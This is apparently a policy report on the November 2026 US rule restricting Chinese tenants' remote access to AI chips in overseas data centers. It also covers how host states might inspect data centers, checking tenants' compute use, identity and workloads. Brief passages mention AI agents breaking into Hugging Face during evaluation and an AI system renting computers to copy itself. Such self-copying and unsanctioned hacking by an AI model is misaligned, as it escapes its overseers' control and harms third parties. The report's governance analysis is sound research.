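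A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries, which US regulations call Country Group D:5, include China (with Hong Kong), Russia, Iran and North Korea.

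Suppose the British operator near Lisbon orders 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips from a server maker in Taiwan. A company in Singapore, whose ultimate parent is in Shanghai, plans to rent all of them. The server maker would need a US licence to send the machines to Portugal, even though neither it nor the operator is American, because the rule depends on where the tenant's ultimate parent is rather than on the tenant's own address.

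The rule covers computers that contain the chips, along with related software and technology. US export law often exempts a foreign-made product if only a small share of its value comes from American parts. According to Morrison Foerster's analysis, this exemption does not apply here, so a supplier cannot avoid the rule by putting the chips into a larger foreign machine.

BIS will review applications case by case, so it could approve some Chinese tenants with conditions. Officials can treat a car company that simulates crashes differently from a developer with military customers, but operators will find it hard to predict which tenants they can keep.

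### The threshold in chips

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), summed across all the chips in question. A chip's TPP is roughly the trillions of operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest TPP counts.

An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives

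989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

and the threshold is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

The server maker's 1,000 H100s add up to 15.8 million TPP, well over the line. Newer chips reach it with fewer units.

| Nvidia chip | Operations per second (trillions) | Bit length | TPP per chip | Chips at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 16 | about 15,800 | about 760 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 16 | 36,000 | 333 |
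| B300 | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 | 200 |

The B300 has a high score because of its 4-bit arithmetic, which is fast but imprecise. In 16-bit arithmetic it is about as fast as a B200. So 200 B300s have about 60% of the 16-bit speed of 760 H100s, though the rule treats them as equal. A tenant that trains with longer numbers would therefore reach the limit with less computing power on B300s than on H100s.

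Three of Nvidia's standard 72-chip racks of B300s are enough to exceed the threshold. Together they draw roughly 400 kilowatts, less than 0.5 per cent of the power of a 100-megawatt site. At Glomfjord, the 2,304 B200s in the loan agreement total about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the threshold.

The limit applies to the combined speed of the chips a tenant can use at one time, regardless of how long it uses them. A tenant running just under 760 H100s at 40% of their top speed would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. The tenant could pass that threshold in a little over a year without triggering a US licence requirement.

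However, the threshold is low compared with the amount of computing Chinese companies reportedly rent. In its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, uses an estimate of 670,000 H100s or their equivalent, which it calculates would increase China's supply of advanced AI computing by about 60%. To rent that much while staying under the threshold everywhere, Chinese companies would need to spread their work over about 880 data centers. A few small data centers may escape notice, but large-scale renting could not easily continue undetected if suppliers and operators follow the rule.

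### Linked sites

An operator might try to stay under the limit by dividing a tenant's chips between buildings, so the rule counts the chips in "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Four hundred H100s in Johor and 400 on the Indonesian island of Batam are each below the threshold, but together they have 12.6 million TPP, so the operator needs a licence if the two sites are linked.

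The harder case is a tenant that rents 400 chips from each of several unrelated operators. Each operator may be unaware of the others, and the sites have no shared network until the tenant builds one with its own software. Training one large model this way is awkward because the chips have to exchange data constantly. But the tenant can easily divide among the sites the work of answering users' requests or running many small experiments.

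The firm advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Public comments on the rule are due by 19 January 2027, and the firm expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be important subjects.

### What a supplier has to know

The licence requirement depends on the supplier's "knowledge" of where the chips are going. US export regulations define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregards known facts or deliberately avoids finding out. A server maker therefore cannot protect itself by asking no questions when it receives an order from a new company in Singapore with Mandarin-speaking engineers and a bank guarantee from Shanghai.

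According to the summary, the rule also requires data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, covering direct and indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or the embargoed countries. This is stricter than the practice of many ship registries, which may register a shell company without ever learning who owns or controls it. Under this rule, an operator that checked only the name Spring (SG) would have done too little.

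A diligent operator can still make an honest mistake if a tenant gives it forged documents or if the tenant's chain of owners ends with a trust in the British Virgin Islands. A tenant may also have Chinese founders and engineers but a parent company that has moved its headquarters to Singapore. Checks on ownership and control might reveal these ties, but the licence requirement depends on headquarters. Moving the headquarters could therefore serve the same purpose as changing a ship's flag.

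### When the tenant changes after delivery

The rule continues to apply after a supplier has delivered the chips. If a data center later begins to provide significant computing to a company from China, the data center's owner, operator or other party making the change must obtain a licence, even if that party had nothing to do with the original purchase.

The legal basis is the term "in-country transfer", which BIS has long used for goods that have already left the United States. Such a transfer can be a change in how an item is used or who uses it, even if the item doesn't move. If the South Korean developer near Lisbon cancels its contract and the operator gives the racks to a company from Shanghai, the operator has transferred the chips under US law, even though they are still in the same racks in Portugal.

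This is the part of the rule that most resembles a repeated port inspection. The duty it creates lasts as long as the chips are in use, but the rule doesn't provide for ongoing inspections. US officials have no general right to enter the building in Portugal, and the operator's customer list is private. In most cases BIS would learn of the change only if the operator applied for a licence, a competitor or employee reported it, or the operator came back for more chips and had to answer questions about its tenants.

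### Existing providers and the 90 days

Many data centers already rented large amounts of computing to Chinese companies when the rule took effect. They have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that those without one may "face future export restrictions".

An operator that plans to expand has good reason to take the threat of losing future chip licences seriously, because a Chinese contract is worth little to it if Nvidia's next generation of chips goes to its competitors. An operator that has finished building and expects to sell the business in three years has much less to lose. The threat is therefore weaker for such sites just when supervision may be most needed, although BIS can also add a company to its Entity List and make other companies reluctant to deal with it.

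According to Morrison Foerster, the rule gives goods already in transit a 30-day grace period if they meet certain conditions.

### The exemption for recommender systems

Commercial recommender systems, which choose the next video a social media user sees or the shoes an online shop suggests, do not count towards the licence requirement. BIS considers that they "do not pose the same national security threat" as systems that train and run advanced AI models.

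The exemption protects a large business. ByteDance needs a great deal of computing to recommend TikTok videos to users outside China, and it could hardly move all of that computing to China. If the B200s at Glomfjord served only this purpose, they could exceed the threshold several times over without a licence.

But the same B200 chip can run a recommender system in the afternoon and train a language model overnight. The operator can see that a customer has reserved the chips and may see how heavily they are used, but the tenant usually knows far more about what they are used for. The exemption therefore makes the rule depend on what the tenant does rather than who it is, which can often be established from company records. It also gives Chinese tenants a reason to describe mixed uses as recommendation.

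### Five countries with stricter treatment

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use the data center. The stated reason is a higher-than-normal risk that someone will divert the chips to a place where US law bars them. BIS thus treats smuggling and renting as separate problems. A Japanese company that builds a site for Japanese tenants needs a licence in Johor, Malaysia, but not for the same site in Portugal.

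The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The rule's summary gives no numerical test for adding a country and does not say how one can be removed. The Paris MoU, by contrast, publishes the formula for its black list, so a registry can work out how many detentions it has to avoid.

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this licence requirement if the supplier reports the shipments. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips through overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). So Microsoft can receive chips in Malaysia without a licence, while Malaysia's YTL must wait for one. The worldwide rule on Chinese tenants still limits whom the exempt companies can rent to.

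The exemption makes administrative sense, since the US government can compel a company in Washington state to disclose its records more easily than one in Kuala Lumpur. But it also gives American operators a commercial advantage, because a customer choosing between two sites in Johor may prefer the one whose chips do not depend on a US government decision. Port states apply the shipping conventions to ships of every flag, including those of neighbours and allies, whereas the United States applies a rule of its own that favours American companies.

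To protect the control over chip supply, the rule also requires chip factories to presume that certain advanced chips are for AI data centers, and therefore controlled, unless someone can show otherwise. There are fewer ways to rebut this presumption when the chip's designer is in a country that needs a licence to receive such chips. Otherwise, a designer there might have a Taiwanese factory make a substitute for the Nvidia chips that local data centers could not buy.

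### The rule it replaced

The new rule formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025. The Diffusion Rule divided countries into tiers. Close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, and countries under arms embargoes could hardly buy them at all. Most other countries were limited to about 790 million TPP each through the end of 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s by the calculation used above. Trusted companies could apply to build more under special security conditions.

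The White House said at the time that a government could double its country's limit by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls and technology security. Host states therefore knew how much they would gain by cooperating. Critics objected that the limits insulted friendly countries and would push them towards Chinese suppliers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

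The November rule does not limit how much computing a country may host. Malaysia can have as many chips as its operators can get licences for, and Portugal can have any number for tenants who are not from the listed countries. The rule also drops the Diffusion Rule's control on exporting the weights of some advanced AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. The United States now focuses on the nationality of the people using the computing rather than the total amount in a country, with a separate list for places where it fears smuggling.

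### Whether BIS may control renting at all

The main US law on exports of civilian technology with military uses, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, gives the government power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items. Using a chip remotely from Shanghai does not move it, and BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that renting out computing power in this way was not subject to its regulations. BIS confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from another US law firm. Companies relied on this interpretation to build a business renting out computing power.

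The new rule avoids a direct contradiction by attaching the condition to the chip. BIS claims that a supplier needs permission to ship an item for a particular use, not that a log-in is an export. Export law has long contained such restrictions, for example on goods for missile programmes. Wiley's lawyers conclude that the rule narrows the old exception for cloud computing but does not remove it.

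The argument is strong for new deliveries, because someone sends a chip across a border. It is weaker when a chip has been in Portugal for two years and only the customer changes. The operator would reply that it has transferred nothing and still owns and runs the machine. An American court might have to decide whether the old concept of an in-country transfer covers a change of customer, although the 2018 act shields export decisions from many of the usual legal challenges.

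Morrison Foerster's lawyers also describe several of the rule's statements about earlier data centers with Chinese users as "significant but contestable". Those users' providers had reason to think they needed no licence, because BIS had twice told the industry that its regulations did not cover cloud computing. In May 2025 the agency warned that a licence might be necessary if a supplier knew that a cloud provider would train models for certain military or weapons purposes, but this warning would not have covered an ordinary commercial tenant from China. If BIS now treats some of those older arrangements as breaches, operators could face penalties for doing what its own opinions appeared to allow.

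### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would provide a firmer legal basis by adding remote access to the activities that BIS may control. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, and a companion bill was awaiting a Senate vote at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). An earlier version from 2024 had stalled in the Senate. Freshfields gave the new bill a meaningful chance of passing, possibly as part of the annual defence budget law.

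With this power, BIS could forbid an operator to give a certain tenant remote access to US-origin chips, without having to argue that anyone had exported or transferred them. The bill would also lower the standard of knowledge by covering operators that were merely negligent about who was using their machines. It would not set any threshold or list forbidden customers, so BIS would have to do both in later regulations.

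The Senate and House versions cover different kinds of service. The Senate version covers only infrastructure services, where the customer rents bare machines and installs its own software. In its brief, IAPS objects that a Chinese developer could avoid this by using a managed platform, where the operator looks after the machines and the customer brings its data and model, and recommends adding such platforms. The House version appears to go further and include finished software that customers use over a network, which could give BIS power over access to American AI models as well as chips.

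A broad act could matter well beyond China. In 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic, a US developer, that it needed a licence to export two of its most advanced models or release them to foreign nationals. The department relied on rules about military intelligence, and IAPS finds it unclear whether those rules covered people who only used the models remotely. A broad act would settle that question in the government's favour and also give it authority over a vast range of ordinary online services.

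The act would change little directly for host states. Malaysia, for example, would still not have to find out who uses the computers in Johor. The act would give operators a clearer duty to refuse certain tenants, and BIS would have a better chance of winning in court.

### How governments and companies have responded

The first reactions came within days, several before the rule took effect. None of the four Southeast Asian governments publicly refused to cooperate.

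Singapore called itself a "trusted international business hub". Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* that Singapore was talking to the US authorities and discussing the rule's likely effects with local companies. Indonesia was also reviewing the rule and asking its industry how it would affect investment.

Earlier in 2026, Indonesian officials had gone further and raided the office of Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary at the FBI's request. They found server racks without the graphics processors that should have been in them, which suggests that the chips were never installed there. The raid shows why the United States is suspicious of delivery papers, and that a host country can check a site quickly when another government gives it a reason.

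Thailand gave the most direct answer. On 17 November, one day after BIS released the text, its vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said that the country did not want to be a hub for sending US goods on to China. She said the government would look more closely at the companies involved, "especially data centers". It is too early to know what this scrutiny will consist of, but it is the kind of response that the threat against host states should produce.

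Malaysia asked the US for clarification, particularly about licences and about data centers that sell services to third parties. Investment, Trade and Industry Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said the government would inform all 117 approved data center projects, some running and others under construction, once Washington officially communicated the requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). He added that operators who wanted US chips would have to comply with US regulations.

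A notice to 117 projects would help small operators that might otherwise miss a change in foreign law, but it would only pass on an American requirement. Malaysia has not said that it will collect the operators' answers or check whether they are true.

Brazil, the only country on the list outside Southeast Asia, has attracted little coverage, and its government's position is unclear.

On 17 November, China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Malaysia and Singapore trade heavily with both countries, and a host government that helped to remove Chinese tenants might receive American licences but also face Chinese countermeasures.

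The interim rule has been binding since 19 November, and BIS can enforce it while it reads the comments. Some operators are still waiting for a final version. Serene Nah, who heads the Asia-Pacific business of the American data center company Digital Realty, said that "it's still an interim rule" and that details could change.

The financial effects are harder to assess. Bankers told Teoh that financing deals in Malaysia had stalled and that they expected delays of up to six months, until Washington clarified its intentions. But Teoh reported this on 13 November, three days before BIS released the text and just after Nvidia's chief executive resigned over a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. The stalled loans therefore reflect the scandal and the expectation of some new control. A fair test of the rule itself would be how many of these deals resume once operators know whether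 they can get licences.

It is also unclear who will explain the rule. According to the BIS announcement, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it and directed its release. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US research organisation, who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. BIS will still have to answer operators' questions and decide on their applications. If it interprets the rule differently from its drafters, operators may get conflicting answers.

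### What host states have to answer for

The Bureau of Industry and Security also intends to watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. For those countries, it will consider import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the US export control system. It may also put foreign persons involved in the evasion on the Entity List or temporarily prohibit exports to them.

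These threats extend the November rule beyond companies to host states. But the rule treats operators and host states very differently on each part of the test for an answerable state.

| | Operators and suppliers | Host states |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the tenant | Must trace ownership and control | No duty |
| Stopping the tenant | Must get a licence or refuse the business above the threshold | No stated duty, but risk a penalty if they tolerate evasion |
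| Cost of failure | Loss of chips, legal penalties | Trade and licensing measures, if the US government chooses |

Import restrictions could hurt a country's factories and farms as well as its data centers, so a government might lose more from them than it earns by hosting AI companies. In shipping, a negligent flag state is harmed only when shipowners leave its registry, but here the United States threatens to act against the state itself.

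But it has not explained what a state must do to avoid the penalty. "Tolerate" suggests that a government knew about evasion and let it continue, or at least should have known. Malaysia's inquiry into Megaspeed's chips began only after the scandal became public. American officials could call that tolerance or cooperation, and their choice might depend on how the latest trade negotiations were going. Because the penalty depends so loosely on supervision, it gives a government some reason to supervise and perhaps a stronger reason to stay on good terms with Washington.

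Being on the list already burdens the five countries, because every operator there without an American parent needs a licence, however careful it is. Thailand, for example, would have more reason to improve its supervision if it could expect to leave the list after setting up a register of data center tenants and a team to verify it.

The duty is also narrow. Host states have to prevent Chinese companies, and those of the other embargoed countries, from getting computing that US law denies them. They don't have to check what a South Korean, French or American tenant is doing. If the developer near Lisbon trained a model that helped criminals break into hospitals, the rule wouldn't require Portugal to notice. For a Chinese tenant, the location of its headquarters and the size of its rental decide whether a licence is needed, regardless of whether it is doing anything harmful.

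A host government that wanted to supervise data center tenants properly could still use the rule. Operators now have to find out who owns their larger customers to keep their supply of chips, and many will keep files that no host government has asked for before. Malaysia could require copies of those files as a condition of an operator's permit. This would add little work for operators, who have to collect the information anyway, and it would give Malaysian officials their first systematic list of who is renting computers in their country.

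## What an inspector could check inside a data center

If Malaysia required operators to hand over their files on tenants, someone would still have to check that the files were accurate. A port inspector compares a ship's certificates with the ship. A data center inspector would have to compare the operator's records with the machines and the work they have done, which is easy for some questions and almost impossible for others.

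| Question | Main records | Who holds them | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the chips there? | Delivery papers, serial numbers, electricity bills | Supplier, operator, power company | Good if someone visits |
| Who is the tenant? | Contract, identity documents, payments | Cloud seller, banks | Poor against shell companies |
| How much compute has it used? | Bills for chips and hours | Cloud seller, operator | Good at one operator, poor across several |
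| What did it use the compute for? | Power and network measurements, code, data | Operator, tenant | Rough without the tenant's code |

### Whether the chips are there

An official can walk through the building, count the servers and compare their serial numbers with the supplier's delivery list. When Indonesian officials raided Megaspeed's subsidiary, they needed only a visit to discover that the racks held no graphics processors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of supervising AI hardware by how close they are to working, and puts physical inspection among those governments could use today. The main drawback of inspection is the labour it takes.

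An inspector's count of servers is valid only for the day of the visit, because the operator can move them the next morning. The site's electricity meter gives a rough check between visits. A thousand H100s under heavy load, including the servers that house them, use close to a million kilowatt-hours a month, so a very low reading would show that an operator claiming to run them that way was not. But a meter reading doesn't show whether the chips are training AI or running a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring raises a false alarm.

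Chips could also help to prove where they are. A trusted server in Singapore sends a random number to a chip that is supposedly in Johor, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it. Because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, a round trip to Shanghai, some 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds. If the reply arrives in two milliseconds, the chip cannot be in China. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method still needs some engineering, and it would show where a chip is but not who is using it.

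### Who the tenant is

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) used company privacy policies and interviews to examine what operators and cloud sellers already know about their customers. The companies typically collect names, billing addresses, bank details, tax numbers and the IP addresses customers log in from. Customers can fake much of this, or give the genuine details of a shell company.

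Banks check risky customers more strictly, and may pay for an intelligence report on a company's ultimate owners. Heim and colleagues suggest applying the same checks to the largest users of compute. This would be far too expensive to do for every customer, but few customers rent thousands of chips.

Egan and Heim turned the idea into a plan for the United States in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). The government would set a threshold in total computing operations and revise it as training methods improved. Providers would have to identify customers above the threshold, look for signs of fraud, keep records and report anyone who matched a high-risk profile. Officials could then order a provider to cut off a customer.

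Egan and Heim argue that regulating rented access to computing gives a government finer control than restricting chip sales, because a provider can end a customer's access at any time. They therefore oppose a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers, under which they expect US companies to lose business while China builds its own capacity. They also want providers to confirm that each customer is a legitimate legal entity, in case an AI system tries to rent computers to copy itself onto.

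### How much compute the tenant has used

A cloud seller's billing records show how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and the customer can hardly falsify them. An inspector can multiply the number of chips by their top speed and the rental time to get the most computing the customer could have done. The actual amount is lower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The share of top speed that the work achieves is called utilisation.

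Suppose the South Korean developer near Lisbon rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days and runs them at 40% utilisation. At 989 trillion operations per second for each chip, and with about 2.6 million seconds in 30 days, the total is

1,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × (2.6 × 10⁶) ≈ 10²⁴ operations.

That is a hundredth of the 10²⁶ operations at which California's frontier AI law applies, and a tenth of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. At the same rate, the developer would need nearly ten months to reach the EU threshold and about eight years to reach California's. To reach 10²⁶ in 90 days, it would need about 32,500 H100s.

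Heim and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10²⁶ operations would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. At the speed used here, about 38,000 would be enough. Estimates of training compute often differ this much because they depend on assumptions about chip speed and how well the software uses the chips. The operator can replace some of these assumptions with measurements, since H100s contain counters that record operations and memory traffic.

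The larger problem, as with the chip rule's threshold, is a tenant that spreads its work over unrelated operators, because each bill covers only one operator. Bank customers do something similar when they split a large payment to stay below a reporting limit. Heim and colleagues recommend that operators report in a common format and track how fast a customer uses compute as well as the running total. A tenant that runs part of a training job and then moves on would show a suspiciously high rate even if its total at each operator stayed low. Somebody would still have to add up the reports across borders. Billing records would also miss a company that uses its own chips, because nobody bills it for them.

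### What Anthropic's disclosure changes

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of these models advanced the state of the art. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, credited rapid progress in algorithms, which lets a developer get more from the same amount of computing.

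Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss some highly capable models, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026). As an example, McCandlish said that regulation did not cover a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the rules relied on the threshold. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) had reported this gap in September. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, although McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

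At 40% utilisation, Glomfjord's 2,304 B200s could perform 10²⁵ operations in eight weeks but would need about 18 months to reach 10²⁶. A host that used a threshold of 10²⁶ would probably never inspect a tenant there.

Some proposed international agreements on AI assume that inspectors can find dangerous training by watching the largest clusters. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum writer backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's disclosure about training compute very bad news for such agreements. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic had said only "most" and that its strongest models may well have used more compute. He added that what matters is how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. That amount falls as methods improve. If an ability takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations today and new methods make training three times as efficient, the next developer will need only 10²⁶.

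A run of fixed size also becomes harder to notice as sites grow. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at one data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, the share of the largest site's capacity that a 10²⁶ run takes up falls by more than two-thirds each year.

So a very large bill is still a good reason to question a tenant, but inspectors can no longer assume that a tenant with a modest bill needs no questioning. A lower threshold would help, though it would require more checks. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. That seems manageable next to the roughly 16,000 ship inspections that Paris MoU members carry out each year. But no training threshold would catch a criminal who downloads a finished model and runs it on a few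 chips.

### What the chips were used for

An operator can learn something about a tenant's work without reading its code. Training a large model typically keeps thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular traffic between them and little to the outside world. A chatbot service produces uneven demand and constant traffic with users. Software can detect these patterns in measurements of power, memory and network use, which many operators already collect to keep machines running.

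Heim and colleagues report that such software reached 95% accuracy in one set of tests on AI workloads of ten different designs. The researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, under tidier conditions than a commercial data center would have. Even 95% may be too low. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 large jobs in a month, ten of which train frontier models, and the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would flag nine or ten of the ten training runs and about 50 of the other jobs, so roughly five alerts in six would be false. A tenant that wanted to hide could also change its pattern of use, though this would probably slow its work. Ansari found no systematic tests of the software against tenants that try to hide.

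Training has also become harder to recognise. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that after models have learned from text, a second stage called reinforcement learning teaches them to solve science problems and write code. Radar Digital gives Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. The three versions predicted text almost equally well after the first stage, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of abilities. During reinforcement learning, a model generates huge numbers of practice answers, which can look much like serving customers. Software that recognises only the first stage could therefore miss training that makes a model more capable.

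The tenant could keep the records instead. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log each job's type, user and chip-hours, so that auditors can check a public summary. They concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version, but estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. An error of that size on a total of 10²⁶ operations could still hide six times as much computing as the Lisbon developer used in its month.

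The purpose of a training run is even harder to determine. A company training a model to find software flaws could produce the same measurements whether it meant to fix the flaws or exploit them. To tell which, an inspector would need to see the data, test the model or know a good deal about the people involved.

### Four jobs for operators, and what the law requires

Heim and colleagues argue that governments should use operators much as they use banks against money laundering. They give them four roles.

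| Role | What the operator near Lisbon would do | How feasible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Securing | Guard the building, the network and the models stored there | Works against ordinary criminals, probably not against expert state hackers |
| Record keeping | Log which customer used which chips and for how long | Already routine for billing |
| Verifying | Check who customers are and whether their account of their work fits the measurements | Likely for identity, volume and broad type of work |
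| Enforcing | Reduce or cut off a customer's access | Already routine for whole accounts |

Governments have adopted only parts of this. A US executive order of October 2023 told cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report those that used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. It also required owners to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, which takes at least 50,000 H100s. A cluster of 32,500 H100s could reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, but its owner would not have had to report it. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules for cloud companies in early 2024, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

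The due-diligence duty in the November 2026 chip rule revives part of the know-your-customer idea, but it covers ownership, not what the tenant is doing. The main AI laws put their duties on developers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which cover transparency, safety plans and incident reports. Ansari reviewed the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom in April 2026 and found that all three relied on developers' self-reported compute figures and had no independent technical way to check them.

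### Chips that could report on themselves

Several proposals would build the checks into the hardware so that an inspector would not have to trust the operator. Most of them are far from ready for use, according to Ansari's ratings.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Billing records, site visits, coarse power monitoring, recognising training when the tenant cooperates, cutting off a customer |
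| Needs engineering | Know-your-customer checks, location checks by software, a register of chips |
| Needs research | Tamper-resistant counters, proof of training, chips that stop without a valid licence |
| Speculative | Training runs that several governments must approve, built-in limits on connecting chips |

Nvidia designed the counters in today's H100s to find faults, and people with access to a chip's internal software can reach them, so their usefulness to an inspector depends largely on the operator's honesty. Ansari cites an estimate that a trustworthy version would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough data centers, which means a project that started now would deliver in the 2030s.

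An inspector could use proof of training to check a tenant's account of its work. The tenant saves copies of its model at intervals during training, together with a record of the data it used. The inspector picks a few of the intervals at random, reruns them and sees whether the results match the saved copies. A match would confirm that the declared training took place, but it would not rule out other work. To limit how much other work there could be, the inspector would compare the declared work with the chip-hours on the tenant's bill. If the declared work accounts for 95% of them, at most 5% remains for anything undisclosed.

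### Trade secrets

A tenant may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the model that an inspector wants to examine. The data center's operator may compete with the tenant, since Microsoft and Google both rent out computing and develop AI. The host government may also own a stake in a competitor. Operators generally promise to look at customers' data only with permission, to fix a fault, or to obey a legal order, and they would lose customers if they broke that promise.

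Inspectors can do much of the checking without seeing code or data, because the chips, payments and total compute appear in business records. But a rival that knew how many chips a developer had rented, and since when, could make a fair guess at the size of its next model and the month of its release. Egan and Heim are therefore a little optimistic in concluding that using such records involves no real loss of privacy. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing Anthropic's figures had a competitive downside. The usual solution is to leave the detailed records with the operator and let officials see them only for very large tenants or after a formal request.

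Questions about the model itself need a stronger method, confidential computing, which uses a sealed area of a chip that even the machine's owner cannot read. A developer could run an agreed safety test there and give the inspector a signed result without revealing the model. H100s have this feature, but Ansari, relying on earlier papers, reports that it covered only one graphics chip at a time, and training a large model takes thousands. Nvidia had said it would extend the feature in a later generation. Researchers have also repeatedly broken into similar sealed areas on Intel processors.

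People bound to secrecy may be more practical for now. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. But this plan is voluntary, and a host state would need a law to require the same access from an unwilling tenant.

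### An inspection near Lisbon

A Portuguese inspector could use existing tools to follow roughly the same steps as a port officer, who checks a ship's papers, looks for grounds for suspicion and then decides whether to inspect further.

The papers would be the operator's file on the South Korean developer, including the rental contract, evidence of who owns the company, a short statement of what it is doing and the bills to date. The inspector would compare the statement with the bills and count a sample of the servers.

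An inspector might have grounds for suspicion if a tenant rents far more chips than its stated work needs, if two supposedly separate customers share a bank account, or if another government sends a warning. A high compute total would also count. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute thresholds to pick out models that deserve scrutiny, and leaving decisions about safeguards to the closer examination that follows.

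For the closer check, the operator would supply its power and network measurements, and the developer would have to explain how it used its chip-hours. If the explanation did not match the measurements, the inspector could ask for an outside evaluation of the model. As a last resort, the inspector could order the operator to suspend the developer's account while leaving other customers' machines running. A mistaken suspension could set the developer back by weeks, so the developer would need a quick appeal and perhaps compensation, which shipowners can claim for an unjustified detention.

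Portugal would first need a law authorising these inspections. They would work best where the operator was honest and only the tenant had something to hide.

### Where the comparison with ships fails

A port inspector starts with certificates whose contents governments have agreed in detail, so a fire door that does not close is plainly a defect. No comparable certificate exists for an AI model or a tenant. Governments have not agreed which tests a model should pass, what score would be good enough or who should run them. De Boer reports in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* that California will certify independent AI auditors, with a public registry due by January 2029. That would establish who may examine a model, but not what counts as safe. Until governments agree on a standard, an inspector near Lisbon can more easily show that a tenant lied about its work than that the work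 is dangerous.

Timing is the other difficulty. A badly maintained ship usually shows signs of it before it sinks, but a 30-day training run can begin and end between two visits. Detaining a ship also keeps the danger in port, whereas a finished model is easy to move. A model with a trillion parameters fills about a terabyte at one byte each, and a connection of 10 gigabits per second can copy that in under 15 minutes. Suspending the tenant after that would stop its work at the site but would not recover the copied model.

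Some models do harm before release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was still evaluating their hacking skills, when an inspector might have been waiting for the results. A host would therefore have to do much of its checking before a tenant first logs in, when it has only documents to examine.

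## How the Financial Action Task Force evaluates and lists countries

The inspection near Lisbon would happen only if Portugal wanted it to. Port inspectors and chip suppliers put pressure mainly on companies, but the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) examines governments directly. Its reviewers check whether a country can find out who owns the money in its banks, and whether officials act on what they learn. These checks are close to the test for an answerable host state, except that they concern bank customers instead of tenants. If a country does badly enough, the FATF puts it on a public list.

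### Standards without a treaty

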